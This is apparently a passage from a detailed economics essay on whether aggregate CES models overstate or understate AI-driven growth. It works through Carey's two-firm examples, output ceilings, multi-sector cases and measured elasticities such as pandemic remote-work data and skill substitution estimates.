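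The elasticity may also not fall if the economy has a great variety of producers. Baqaee and Farhi discuss a model that Hendrik Houthakker published in 1955, in which every producer combines two inputs in fixed proportions. Each producer's elasticity is zero, yet the elasticity of the whole economy is exactly one at every mix of inputs. This is because producers' needs follow a double Pareto distribution, in which some producers need hardly any of one input. However scarce that input becomes, production can move to producers that need less of it. With two firms, production can't shift any further once the more remote-intensive firm does all of it.

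Houthakker's result requires that exact distribution, so, like Carey's two firms, it doesn't describe the actual economy. But it shows that an economy of inflexible producers can have an aggregate elasticity that never falls. In other disaggregated models, σ can even rise as remote work becomes abundant.

### Where would a σ of 10 come from?

σ is a weighted average of the elasticities in the economy, so if it is 10 today, at least one of them must be 10 or more. In Carey's sets 2, 3 and 4, that one is the customers' elasticity. In set 4, if accounting became 1% cheaper relative to bricklaying, customers would buy 44% more of it relative to bricklaying. Customers would not switch this much between services that meet such different needs, though they might between two brands of the same product.

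Carey quotes a much lower value for how readily consumers switch between industries, 0.9, from another paper by Baqaee and Farhi. If θ_c is 0.9 and firms are less flexible than consumers, σ can never exceed 0.9. Remote and non-remote work would then already be complements, and the economy would have a ceiling without any fall in σ. Carey's model is therefore a reply to readers who believe Barnett's estimate of 10, since anyone who accepts the lower elasticities would already reject that estimate.

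The argument also holds without such flexible customers if some of the firms are flexible themselves. Suppose two equally large firms both start with remote work at 34% of their costs. One, perhaps a consultancy that can hold its meetings by video, has an elasticity of 19.9, and the other, perhaps a builder, has an elasticity of 0.1. Because both use the same mix of work, χ is zero and σ is the average of their elasticities, 10. Suppose also that customers treat the two products as complements, with a θ_c of 0.5.

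As remote work becomes cheaper, the flexible firm soon has little non-remote work left to replace. Its product also becomes much cheaper than the builder's, and because customers want both products, they spend a growing share of their money on building. In this economy, σ falls below one when remote work has increased about 4.2-fold.

This version seems more plausible than an economy in which customers abandon bricklaying. It still requires a firm with an elasticity of nearly 20, but only in part of the economy, where that value might describe office work that people could always have done at home. It may also explain why data from such work could produce a high σ that wouldn't last.

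### Two kinds of work, freely mobile

The formula assumes an economy with only two inputs, competitive markets, constant returns to scale and no distortions such as taxes. It also assumes that if prices stay the same, customers divide their spending in the same way at any level of income. This last assumption would probably fail in an economy that became ten times richer, since people spend a smaller share of their income on things like food as they get richer.

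With three or more inputs, σ may fall outside the range of the producers' elasticities. Baqaee and Farhi show that when the quantities of the inputs are given, as in Barnett's projection, the elasticity between two of them is generally not a weighted average of the producers' elasticities. Machines, energy and land would all count as further inputs, but adding them wouldn't make σ constant.

The same problem arises if workers cannot move freely. In sets 2 and 3, σ stays high for so long because bricklayers can take over the accountants' non-remote work. If they could not, non-remote work in accounting and in bricklaying would be two separate inputs. With a θ_i of 0.01, neither firm could make much use of extra remote work, and the value of that work would collapse almost at once. Carey's examples assume that workers can move freely, which is favorable to Barnett's argument.

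Treating all remote work as a single input is also an assumption, and Barnett and Carey both make it. Baqaee and Farhi prove that economists can combine inputs into one only if they all have the same elasticity with any given input outside the group. Almost no economy meets this condition exactly. For example, legal research and graphic design are both remote work, but building firms may find one much easier than the other to substitute for on-site labour.

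These difficulties are much older than the debate about AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists at Cambridge in England, among them Joan Robinson, attacked the idea of adding up all machines and buildings into one quantity called capital. Their opponents in Cambridge, Massachusetts eventually conceded that such a quantity does not always exist. Most economists kept using aggregate production functions anyway. Baqaee and Farhi suggest that this was partly because the critics offered no equally convenient alternative, and because economists then lacked the data and computing power for more detailed models.

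Carey's mechanism keeps every elasticity θ_i fixed and changes only the weights. Golub argues in *GATE review*, citing Ide and Talamàs (2025), that the elasticities might also change over time. Better robots, for instance, would let a computer direct work that now needs a person on site. That would raise θ_i in both of Carey's firms and could postpone or prevent the fall in σ.

Baqaee and Farhi also apply their method to US data, comparing an aggregate model of capital and two kinds of labour with a model of many industries that buy from one another. Dividing the economy into industries barely changes the elasticity between capital and high-skilled labour, which falls from 0.67 to 0.66. The elasticity between capital and low-skilled labour falls from 1.05 to 0.93, which changes the two from weak substitutes to weak complements. Together, these changes reduce the estimated effect of cheaper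 equipment on the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers by a fifth. Baqaee and Farhi present the exercise mainly as a demonstration, and it concerns changes far smaller than a thousandfold increase in one kind of labour.

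## How large is the error in projected output?

In Carey's examples, a falling σ changes projected output by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of more than a hundred. The size of the effect depends mainly on how much remote work increases and how much non-remote work the accounting firm needs.

### Output under the four sets of parameters

The figures below are calculated from Carey's published parameters; he did not report them himself. For any price of remote work, the model's equations determine, in turn, each firm's costs, how customers divide their spending, and how much remote work the economy would use. The calculation finds the price at which the economy uses 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much remote work as at the start. Non-remote work stays fixed, and output starts at 1.

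| R multiplied by | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Aggregate model for set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 2.29 | 4.56 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 2.29 | 39.1 |
| 1,000 | 306 | 228 | 61 | 2.29 | 383 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 270 | 61 | 2.29 | no ceiling |

Set 1, the constant-elasticity case, gives a 306-fold increase instead of the 303-fold increase in Barnett's scenario because its remote share is 34.3% instead of 34%. Sets 2 and 3 start with a slightly lower σ, about 9.57, but an aggregate model with that σ would still project a 304-fold increase.

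For a hundredfold increase in remote work, the aggregation error in sets 2 and 3 is well under 1%. For a thousandfold increase, the aggregate model overstates output by a third in set 2 and fivefold in set 3.

In Set 4, remote work starts with 42% of income, not the 34% in Carey's table, so this set needs a separate comparison. An aggregate model with the 42% share and the same starting σ projects a 383-fold increase in output, about 167 times the output of the two-firm model. Correcting the parameters so that remote work starts at 34% changes little. With that correction, the two-firm model reaches 2.6 times its starting output, while the aggregate model projects 303 times.

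*Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives the same 2.3-fold increase for set 4, but only a 50-fold increase for set 3. The difference may come from Carey's use of Euler's method, which approximates a curve with short straight steps. Output in set 3 stops rising very abruptly, and steps that are too long can misplace the point where it stops.

In set 3, output stays within about 2% of the aggregate projection until remote work has increased 200-fold, then hardly rises. Set 4 stays within about 2% of its own aggregate projection only until remote work has increased fourfold.

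### Where the ceilings come from

In set 3, accounting receives 34% of spending and pays 1% of that to non-remote workers, or 0.34% of all income. Non-remote workers in the whole economy earn 65.68% of all income, so accounting employs only about one in 193 of them at the start.

As remote work becomes abundant, non-remote workers move from bricklaying to accounting. Once they have all moved, accounting has 193 times as much non-remote work as before. If accounting used remote and non-remote work in fixed proportions, its output could rise at most 193-fold.

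Total output rises less, because accounting was only part of what customers bought. With no bricklaying left, the customers' CES function reduces to w_1^(1/ρ_c)·X_1, so

Y = 0.34^(10/9) × 193 ≈ 0.302 × 193 ≈ 58.

The accountants can replace a little of their non-remote work because θ_i is 0.01 rather than zero. This raises the ceiling by about 5%, to 61.

In set 4, non-remote work makes up 25% of the accountants' costs. Their non-remote workers therefore start with 8.5% of all income, out of the 58% that goes to non-remote workers across the economy, so the accountants employ about one non-remote worker in 6.8. The same steps give a ceiling of 2.29.

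For a high θ_c and a θ_1 below one, the general formula is approximately

ceiling = (1−a) · w_1^(1/(θ_c−1)) · (1−a_1)^(−1/(1−θ_1)).

When θ_1 is close to zero and θ_c is high, this is roughly (1−a)/(1−a_1), the non-remote share of costs in the whole economy divided by the non-remote share in accounting. This ratio is 66 for set 3 and 2.3 for set 4. If the accountants in set 3 could halve their need for cleaners and technicians, the ceiling would roughly double.

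The 61-fold increase also requires customers to stop buying bricklaying altogether. If they would still buy some, 61 is too high, even though it is only a fifth of the aggregate projection.

### Growth over ten and twenty years

The next table converts the results for a thousandfold increase in remote work into average annual growth.

| | Output multiplied by | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
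|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 306 | 77% | 33% |
| Set 2 | 228 | 72% | 31% |
| Set 3 | 61 | 51% | 23% |
| Set 4 | 2.29 | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Aggregate model for set 4 | 383 | 81% | 35% |

Growth of 30% a year multiplies output by about 14 in a decade and by about 190 in two decades. Sets 1, 2 and 3 therefore all produce explosive growth over ten years, assuming the whole world grows like this economy. Over twenty years, set 3 falls below the threshold. A fivefold error in the level of output therefore changes the answer over twenty years but not over ten.

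These averages don't show growth in individual years, which matters because Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by annual output. A thousandfold increase in ten years means that remote work roughly doubles every year. In set 3, output would then grow by 33% in the first year, about 95% in the seventh and 56% in the eighth, and then stop growing. Even set 4 would have two explosive years, with growth of 41% and 56%, before slowing to 4% in the third. Explosive growth happens in both sets, and the bottleneck determines how long it lasts.

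If the same increase took twenty years, remote work would grow by about 41% a year. Growth in set 3 would still be explosive from about the seventh year to the fifteenth, but growth in set 4 would never exceed about 26%.

A digital workforce could plausibly double every year for a while. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that the number of AI chips can double in a year, as it has at Nvidia and OpenAI, while the human population cannot. Ten annual doublings would be much harder. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the leading companies' growth could slow once they use a much larger share of the world's computing power. Their growth would then depend on total chip production growing faster, and annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

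### How different the firms are

To isolate the effect of the firms' mix of work, the next calculation keeps accounting's initial share of spending at 34%, remote work's initial share of income at 34%, the initial σ at 10, and θ_i at 0.01. When the firms differ less, θ_c must be higher to keep the initial σ at 10. The aggregate model projects a 303-fold increase in output in every row.

| Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | θ_c required | Output, R multiplied by 1,000 |
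|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 0.05% | 10.0 | 303 |
| 99%, 0.5% | 10.3 | 62 |
| 90%, 5.2% | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| 75%, 12.9% | 25.9 | 2.6 |
| 50%, 25.8% | 170 | 1.3 |

The error grows as the firms become more alike, because moving everyone to accounting then saves less non-remote work. But the lower rows also require customers to switch between accounting and bricklaying more easily than is plausible.

If θ_c stays at 10, σ starts lower. With the mix in the fourth row, σ starts at 3.9, and the aggregate model projects a 237-fold increase in output while the two-firm model projects a 2.4-fold increase. The error is still about a hundredfold. With the mix in the last row, σ starts at 0.6, so output has a ceiling in both models. The aggregate model projects an increase of 84% and the two-firm model 19%, a small difference by comparison. Large errors arise when an economy starts with σ well above one and ends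 with σ below one.

But they don't require flexible customers. In the economy with a flexible consultancy and an inflexible builder, σ also starts at 10. Output there rises 3.0-fold when remote work increases tenfold, 4.1-fold when it increases a hundredfold, and 4.2-fold when it increases a thousandfold.

In that case, total output can rise to at most about 4.2 times its starting level. All non-remote workers end up in building, which had half of them at the start, so building output roughly doubles. Consulting becomes practically free, and customers with a θ_c of 0.5 then get twice as much total output from each unit of building as they did at the start. Spread over a decade, the total increase amounts to growth of about 15% a year, far below the 77% that an aggregate model projects.

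### How flexible each firm is

The following calculation varies θ_i for a thousandfold increase in remote work, keeping the mix of work fixed at that of either set 3 or set 4. In set 4, θ_c varies between 41 and 44 to hold the starting σ at 10.14.

| θ_i | Output with set 3's mix | Output with set 4's mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 228 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 8.9 |
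| 0.9 | 302 | 98 |
| Aggregate model | 304 | 383 |

If the accountants need only 1% non-remote work, a θ_i of 0.5 almost eliminates the error. Output still has a ceiling, but at more than 5,000 times its starting level, far beyond what a thousandfold increase in remote work could reach. If they need 25%, the same θ_i leaves output at less than a fortieth of the aggregate projection, and even a θ_i of 0.9 leaves it at about a quarter of the projection.

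An economist would therefore need to know both θ_i, which cannot be inferred from today's σ, and how much non-remote work the most computer-based firms require.

### How large the increase in remote work is

The error depends on how far remote work expands beyond the point where the bottleneck begins. If remote work increased 10,000-fold, the aggregate model would project output at about 3,050 times its starting level. Under sets 2 and 3, output would still be about 270 and 61 times its starting level, so the aggregate model would overstate it by factors of about 11 and 50.

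Nobody knows which increase to expect. In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett assumes that a digital worker needs 10^14 FLOP/s. Erdil and Besiroglu base their central estimate on a human brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s, with 10^16 at the high end. At 10^15, the chips that Barnett expected to increase remote work a thousandfold would increase it only a hundredfold. Sets 1, 2 and 3 would then give about the same projected output, and only set 4 would differ. A better estimate of how much compute a digital worker needs could thus settle part of the disagreement without new evidence on σ.

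For the same reason, Barnett's main claim, that output could expand more than tenfold, is more robust than a 300-fold projection. In sets 2 and 3, output reaches ten times its starting level after only about a 30-fold increase in remote work, long before the bottleneck. The claim fails in set 4 and in the economy with the inflexible builder, where output never grows tenfold, however many digital workers there are.

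### How many workers move

In the calculations so far, displaced remote workers do not take up non-remote work. If they do, and both kinds of work pay the same, output after a thousandfold increase changes as follows.

| Displaced workers who move | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 228 | 61 | 2.3 |
| Half | 306 | 257 | 77 | 3.1 |
| All | 307 | 274 | 93 | 4.0 |

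Moving workers raises output most in the economies with the tightest bottlenecks, so it reduces the aggregation error. In set 4, the error falls from 167-fold to about 97-fold if all the workers move. Output then grows about 15% a year on average over a decade, roughly half the threshold for explosive growth.

The free movement of non-remote workers between the two firms matters much more. If they could not switch firms, and displaced remote workers did not retrain, unlimited remote work would still raise output 306-fold in set 1, but by only 118% in set 2, 1.6% in set 3 and 0.7% in set 4. Set 3's 61-fold increase therefore depends almost entirely on bricklayers taking jobs as cleaners and technicians for accountants.

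## Can splitting the economy raise projected growth instead?

Carey's economies start with a high elasticity, and in three of the four it eventually falls. An economy can also start with a low elasticity that rises as remote work gets cheaper. An aggregate model then projects too little growth. Economists who study aggregation have known since the 1950s that an economy can be more flexible than any of the firms in it.

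### Inflexible firms in a flexible economy

The classic case is Houthakker's fixed-proportion firms, which together have an elasticity of one. Suppose one of these firms needs r hours of remote work and n hours of non-remote work to make one unit of output, which sells for 1. If the hourly wages are v and w, the firm can cover its costs only if vr + wn is at most 1.

When remote work becomes cheaper, some firms that need a lot of it can afford to open. If non-remote wages rise, some firms that need a lot of non-remote work close. No firm changes its proportions, but the economy as a whole uses more remote work per hour of non-remote work. The size of the shift depends on how many firms are close to breaking even. In Houthakker's Pareto distribution, the total capacity of firms with needs near r and n is proportional to r^(g−1)·n^(h−1), where g and h are positive constants. Adding up the firms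 that operate gives

Y = C·R^(g/(1+g+h))·N^(h/(1+g+h)),

where C is a constant. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so remote and non-remote workers always divide the total wage bill in the ratio g to h.

The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling both kinds of work less than doubles output. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, traces this to Houthakker's assumption that every firm has limited capacity, so output can grow only if less efficient firms open. Jones finds this undesirable in a model of ideas, because a firm that discovers a better method can use it for everything it makes.

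Other distributions of firms give other elasticities. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look for the distribution that produces a CES function in an economy that uses AI. In their model, firms must complete a fixed sequence of steps for each unit of output. AI can do several steps in a row, and a worker then checks only the last result. For example, AI might find data, analyze it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

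In a model by Demirer and colleagues, each firm needs fixed amounts of checking, manual work and capital per unit of output. Firms differ in how effectively they can use AI, so cheaper checking changes which firms find AI worthwhile. Total output can then be an exact CES function of the three inputs, so splitting an economy into firms need not produce any aggregation error.

The conditions are strict. All firms must organise their work in the same way and use equally productive capital, and they may differ only in how effective AI turns out to be. The authors also assume that the aggregate elasticity is below one, and their method works for any such value, so it doesn't help an economist choose one. The weights in the function depend on how firms arrange their work around AI. If better AI led firms to rearrange it, the weights would change and economists would have to refit the function.

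### Moving production between factories

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured how much flexibility an economy gains in this way, using census data on capital and labour at more than 180,000 US manufacturing plants a year. They used the same weighted average that applies to Carey's two firms, with plants in place of firms and capital in place of remote work.

To estimate how easily a plant can replace workers with machines, the researchers compared plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. Because these wage differences last for decades, the comparison should measure how plants respond in the long run. High wages might also reflect more skilled workers or better technology, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only wage differences they could trace to causes such as climate (people accept lower pay in places with pleasant weather). The results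 were similar.

The elasticity of substitution was about 0.3 to 0.5 for an individual plant and 0.5 to 0.7 for the whole manufacturing sector. Roughly a third of the sector's substitution came from production moving between plants.

The figures for 1987 show how the two levels are related. The average plant had an elasticity of 0.43. The weight on movement between plants (χ in the formula) averaged only 0.1, because plants in the same industry use fairly similar mixes of capital and labour. Customers switch readily between such plants, with elasticities of 3 to 7, but purchased materials account for about half of costs and dampen the effect, which leaves an elasticity of about 2.9. The weighted average is

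0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 ≈ 0.68,

which matches the average elasticity that Oberfield and Raval report for an industry. Movement between industries raises it only slightly, to 0.72 for all of manufacturing.

If the same elasticities applied to remote and non-remote work, using a plant's value of 0.4 for the whole economy would give an output ceiling of 1.3 times today's output, with α = 0.34 and non-remote work fixed. Using the economy-wide value of 0.6 would give a ceiling of 1.9 times. The two kinds of work would be easier to substitute across the economy than within a plant, but they would still be complements.

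Oberfield and Raval also tracked how the weights changed over time. With the individual elasticities held at their 1997 values, the manufacturing elasticity fell only from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. The weights can therefore be stable for decades, at least while the relative quantities of capital and labour change by much less than a factor of a thousand.

### A small sector that takes over

The next example, an original, unpublished calculation, reverses Carey's. One sector starts with 2% of customers' spending. Half its costs go to remote work, which it can easily substitute for non-remote work (θ_1 = 5). The other sector starts with the remaining 98% of spending. Remote work makes up 34% of its costs, and its elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work is 0.3. The elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' products, θ_c, is 3. As in Carey's examples, workers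 can move between the sectors, and the total amount of non-remote work stays fixed.

At the start, the inflexible sector has nearly all the weight:

σ = 0.002 × 3 + 0.022 × 5 + 0.976 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41.

An aggregate model with this σ has a ceiling at 1.34 times today's output.

| R multiplied by | Flexible sector's share of spending | σ | Output, two sectors | Output, aggregate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
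| 1 | 2% | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 31% | 2.3 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8 | 6.9 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 2.9 | 46.5 | 1.34 |

After a thousandfold increase in remote work, the aggregate model understates output by a factor of about 35. Over ten years, it projects average growth of 3% a year, while the two-sector model projects 47%. The higher figure would be well above the threshold for explosive growth if the whole world grew at that rate.

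σ rises above one when remote work has only slightly more than doubled. At that point the two projections of output differ by just 2–3%, so an economist watching GDP would see little sign of the change. Even if the flexible sector started with only 0.2% of spending, output would eventually reach about 17 times its starting level. Economic statistics could easily miss such a small sector, or combine it with less flexible businesses.

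The 46.5-fold increase is very uneven. The flexible sector's output rises about 14,000-fold, while the other sector's output, which used to be nearly everything people bought, rises by only 20%. If the first sector produced online entertainment and the second produced food, housing and medical care, people would have vastly more entertainment and slightly more of everything else. With a θ_c of 3, customers in the model regard this as a huge improvement, though many real people probably would not.

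The example also assumes that remote work can replace almost all the non-remote work in the flexible sector. Barnett assumed the same kind of flexibility for the whole economy, but here it applies to only 2% of the economy at the start.

### Which sector governs the outcome

As remote work becomes almost free, costs fall towards zero in a sector with an elasticity above one, because it can do without non-remote work. In a sector with an elasticity below one, costs stop falling at some point because the sector still has to pay non-remote workers. In an economy with one of each, the first sector's product therefore keeps getting cheaper relative to the second's.

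If θ_c is above one, customers spend a growing share of their money on the cheap product, and output grows without limit. If θ_c is below one, their spending shifts toward the expensive product, and output approaches a ceiling. The table gives the result for every combination, assuming both sectors use some of each kind of work.

| | Both sectors below one | One above, one below | Both sectors above one |
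|---|---|---|---|
| θ_c below one | Ceiling | Ceiling | No ceiling |
| θ_c above one | Ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

One flexible sector is enough to remove the ceiling when customers are flexible, and one inflexible sector is enough to create it when they are not. Carey's sets 2, 3 and 4 belong in the bottom left of the table, and the economy with the consultancy and the builder belongs in the top middle.

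By the same reasoning, σ in the middle column settles at the lower of θ_c and the flexible sector's elasticity if customers are flexible, and at the higher of θ_c and the inflexible sector's elasticity if they are not. In the example above, σ approaches 3, the customers' elasticity, rather than 5. Almost all non-remote workers end up in the inflexible sector, so the economy can use more remote work per non-remote worker only if customers buy even more from the flexible sector.

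Jones's working paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes something similar in a model of why some countries are much richer than others. When consumers can easily substitute one good for another, GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy, which Jones calls a superstar effect. But when firms need one another's products and cannot easily replace them, the least productive parts matter most.

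Changing only θ_c in the example shows how much depends on it. σ starts at about 0.41 in every row.

| θ_c | Output, R multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.46 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 46.5 |

Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of about 1 for customers switching between manufacturing industries, and Carey quotes 0.9 for consumers. With either value, the flexible sector adds very little, and the aggregate model's projection of 1.3 is nearly right. An elasticity of 3 is therefore too high for a choice between entertainment and housing.

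But a high elasticity is realistic for a choice between similar products in the same industry, where Oberfield and Raval found values of 3 to 7. Suppose some accounting firms learn to work almost entirely with AI while others keep their old methods. Customers could switch to the AI-based firms, and the whole industry would become flexible even if most of its firms never changed. Measurements of the average accounting firm today would miss this. However, the industry needs at least one firm that can work this way, and no roofing company can yet mend a roof with remote work alone. If customers were unwilling to replace roofing with other industries' products, spending would shift towards roofing and similar industries.

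### Purchases between firms

In an actual economy, firms also sell to one another, which increases the gains from higher productivity. Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, puts purchases from other firms at about half the value of everything firms produce. If every firm learns to make 10% more from the same inputs, prices fall by about 10%. Since purchases from other firms are half of costs, these cheaper purchases lower prices by about another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is about 20%, so the multiplier is 1/(1−0.5), or 2.

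This multiplier applies to the technology term A in Barnett's formula. If AI doubled every firm's productivity and purchases remained at half of costs, A would rise fourfold. An economist who estimated A from productivity gains inside individual firms would therefore underestimate it. The multiplier doesn't apply to additional digital workers, because the share parameter α already includes the remote work that firms buy through their suppliers. One percent more remote work still raises output by α percent.

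Purchases remain at half of costs only if firms' elasticities are equal to one. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, examine what happens otherwise. In their model, every sector uses labour and other sectors' products, and the same elasticity θ applies to all these inputs. With two sectors that buy from each other, output stays finite as long as

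s_1·s_2·(z_1·z_2)^(θ−1) < 1.

Here s_1 and s_2 are the shares of costs that the two sectors initially spend on each other's products, and z_1 and z_2 are the factors by which their productivity rises. If θ is one or less, higher productivity cannot break this condition. If θ is above one, a large enough increase breaks it, and prices fall to zero.

The next table, also an original calculation, applies their model to two sectors that each spend half their costs on the other's product.

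| Productivity in both sectors multiplied by | Output, θ = 0.5 | Output, θ = 1 | Output, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 9 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | no limit |

With θ at 1.5, firms replace labour with one another's products as those products become cheaper. Once productivity has tripled, these purchases make up 87% of costs, which raises the multiplier from 2 to about 7.5. Once productivity has quadrupled, purchases make up all costs, and firms can produce everything without labour. With θ at 0.5, tripling productivity reduces purchases to 29% of costs and the multiplier to 1.4.

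The effect of progress in one sector also depends on progress in the other. Simultaneous improvements raise output by more than the sum of their separate gains if θ is above one, and by less if it is below one. A forecast that adds up the benefits of AI industry by industry can therefore be too low or too high.

Nakano and Nishimura doubt that prices would fall to zero. This could happen only if a finite quantity of other products could completely replace labour, which the CES function allows whenever θ is above one, even if nobody knows how to do it. In practice, it would require a fully automated supply chain. Present-day factories are also less flexible than the right-hand column assumes. Oberfield and Raval estimated elasticities of substitution of about 0.6 to 1.0 between purchased materials and a plant's own capital and labour. Purchases between firms therefore probably multiply productivity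 gains, but current data provide no evidence that the multiplier would grow without limit.

### New methods and new goods

All these models assume a fixed set of products, and nearly all assume a fixed set of ways to make them. A builder with a θ_i of 0.1 can hardly use more remote work with today's methods, but someone might invent a method designed for abundant remote work, such as sending a factory detailed digital instructions for every part of a house.

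Jones (2004) models this by distinguishing a single production technique from the set of all techniques discovered so far. Each technique works best with a particular ratio of inputs and allows little substitution away from it. When the ratio changes a lot, a firm can switch techniques, so the elasticity across the whole set is higher than that of any one technique. If the quality of new techniques follows Pareto distributions, expected output is a Cobb-Douglas function of the inputs, and the long-run elasticity is one. Unlike Houthakker's model, this one does not require capacity limits on firms, and doubling all inputs doubles output.

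Jones tested the result with a simulation of capital and labour in which each technique had an elasticity of 0.5. He drew about 500 techniques at random, then repeated this 1,000 times with different amounts of capital. A Cobb-Douglas function predicted that 1% more capital would raise output by 0.33% on average, and the simulated increase was 0.325%.

The evidence that ideas follow a Pareto distribution is mixed. Jones cites a study of German and US patents in which this distribution accurately described the most valuable patents, but a lognormal distribution fitted the full range better. He also cites Samuel Kortum's theoretical argument that if exceptionally good ideas were rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, discoveries would improve on existing methods by less and less, and growth would eventually die out.

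Oberfield and Raval reach a similar conclusion in a different way. When labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, inventors have a reason to develop different technologies. In their model, if the elasticity is below one with existing technology, these inventions raise it towards one but never above it.

New methods could therefore raise output a great deal without producing Barnett's optimistic scenario. With σ at one, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about tenfold, which is a little short of explosive growth if the increase is spread over ten years. Finding the new methods would also take time, although a large supply of digital researchers might speed up the search.

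New goods could also make customers more flexible. The online discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* includes the argument that richer people would spend more on things like semiconductors and advanced medical equipment, rather than mainly on more houses. These products contain a lot of design work relative to their weight. If that is right, spending would move towards products that benefit from cheap remote work, even without a high θ_c. But richer people also buy more nursing and restaurant meals, and a new medical device may need staff to operate it.

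Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects more broadly to models with bottlenecks, criticising Jones's recent work on AI for assuming that production always requires the same tasks. The economy grew without automating horseshoeing, for example, because cars replaced horses. If AI let the economy avoid other slow tasks in the same way, a model based on today's tasks would project too low a ceiling. But cars also created a need for mechanics and road builders, so the effect on growth depends on how much non-remote work the replacements require.

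## What elasticities have been measured?

Barnett's optimistic σ of 10, his pessimistic 0.5 and the lower values that Carey quotes against him are a mix of estimates from data and assumptions that economists chose to run a simulation, a practice called calibration. Only one of the estimates appears to concern remote and non-remote work, and its definition of "remote" differs from the one in Barnett's projection.

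### The pandemic

In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett fitted the CES function to US data from 2008 onwards and got a σ of 12.9. Most of the variation in those data occurred over a few months in 2020, when about a third of American workers began working from home. GDP fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett reasoned that output would have fallen much further if work at home were a poor replacement for work on site. He also attributed part of the fall to the millions of people who had stopped working altogether.

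A rough calculation shows how strong this inference is. Suppose 5% of workers were remote before the pandemic and 38% during it, pay was equal at the start, and nobody stopped working. The CES function then gives the following falls in output.

| σ | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 12.9 | 4% |
| No limit | 0% |

This evidence seems to rule out a σ below one, because output would then have fallen by more than a quarter, but it hardly distinguishes between high values. If the switch to remote work caused the whole 9.2% fall, σ was about 5 (or about 3.5 if 10% of workers were already remote). For σ to be 12.9, other causes must account for about 5.5 of the 9.2 percentage points. If other causes account for the whole fall, remote and on-site work are perfect substitutes.

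The recorded fall may also understate the true one. Barnett notes that a video consultation can be worth less to a patient than a visit to the clinic, and that official statistics may miss the difference. If the true fall was twice the recorded one, and remote work caused all of it, σ was only about 2.

Carey makes two objections. One, which seems the weaker, is that Barnett's estimate doesn't account for the government stimulus that held output up in 2020. Payments to households kept people spending, but they couldn't make a lawyer more productive at home. Some of the 9.2% fall probably came from customers staying away rather than from remote work, and that would make the true σ higher.

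He also objects that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move. Lawyers worked from home but bricklayers didn't, so the episode shows little about what would happen if someone tried to replace bricklaying with work at a computer.

This problem is made worse by a difference in definitions. In the pandemic data, remote work means working from home, but in Barnett's projection it means any task that a person could do through a computer, wherever that person sits. An accountant who took her laptop home in April 2020 increased the amount of remote work under the pandemic definition but not under Barnett's. The figure of 12.9 therefore measures how well an accountant at home replaces the same accountant in an office, while the projection depends on how well more accounting can replace bricklaying.

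Barnett's alternative reading of the pandemic is that much office work could have been done remotely all along. This is nearly the same point, and it also removes the main evidence for a σ of 10.

### Skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett also looked for a published elasticity between inputs similar to remote and in-person work, and chose skilled and unskilled labour. He argued that remote work is mental rather than physical, and that jobs requiring a degree are more likely to be remote. He cited a meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates were between 1 and 3, but the meta-analysts thought the true value was closer to 4.

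Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024), in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, put the average elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor at 4, with a lower bound of 2, and found smaller values in developing countries. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), by the same four economists, collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and arrived at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States, which would make the two kinds of worker complements rather than substitutes.

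The disagreement arises from how economists estimate σ. Most compare changes in the relative supply of graduates with changes in their relative pay. If graduates become 10% more numerous relative to other workers and their relative pay falls by 2.5%, the ratio of the fall in pay to the rise in supply is 0.25. This ratio is 1/σ, so σ is 4. A ratio of 0.1 would make σ 10, and a ratio of zero would make it infinite. When the ratio is small, small errors in it therefore become large errors in σ. The raw estimates in the 2021 collection run from −437 to 1,000.

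Attenuation bias is one of two biases that distort the average. Inaccurate data on wages and employment pull estimates of 1/σ towards zero, which raises the implied σ. Havranek and colleagues found that studies estimating 1/σ gave values of σ about 1.5 higher, on average, than studies estimating σ directly.

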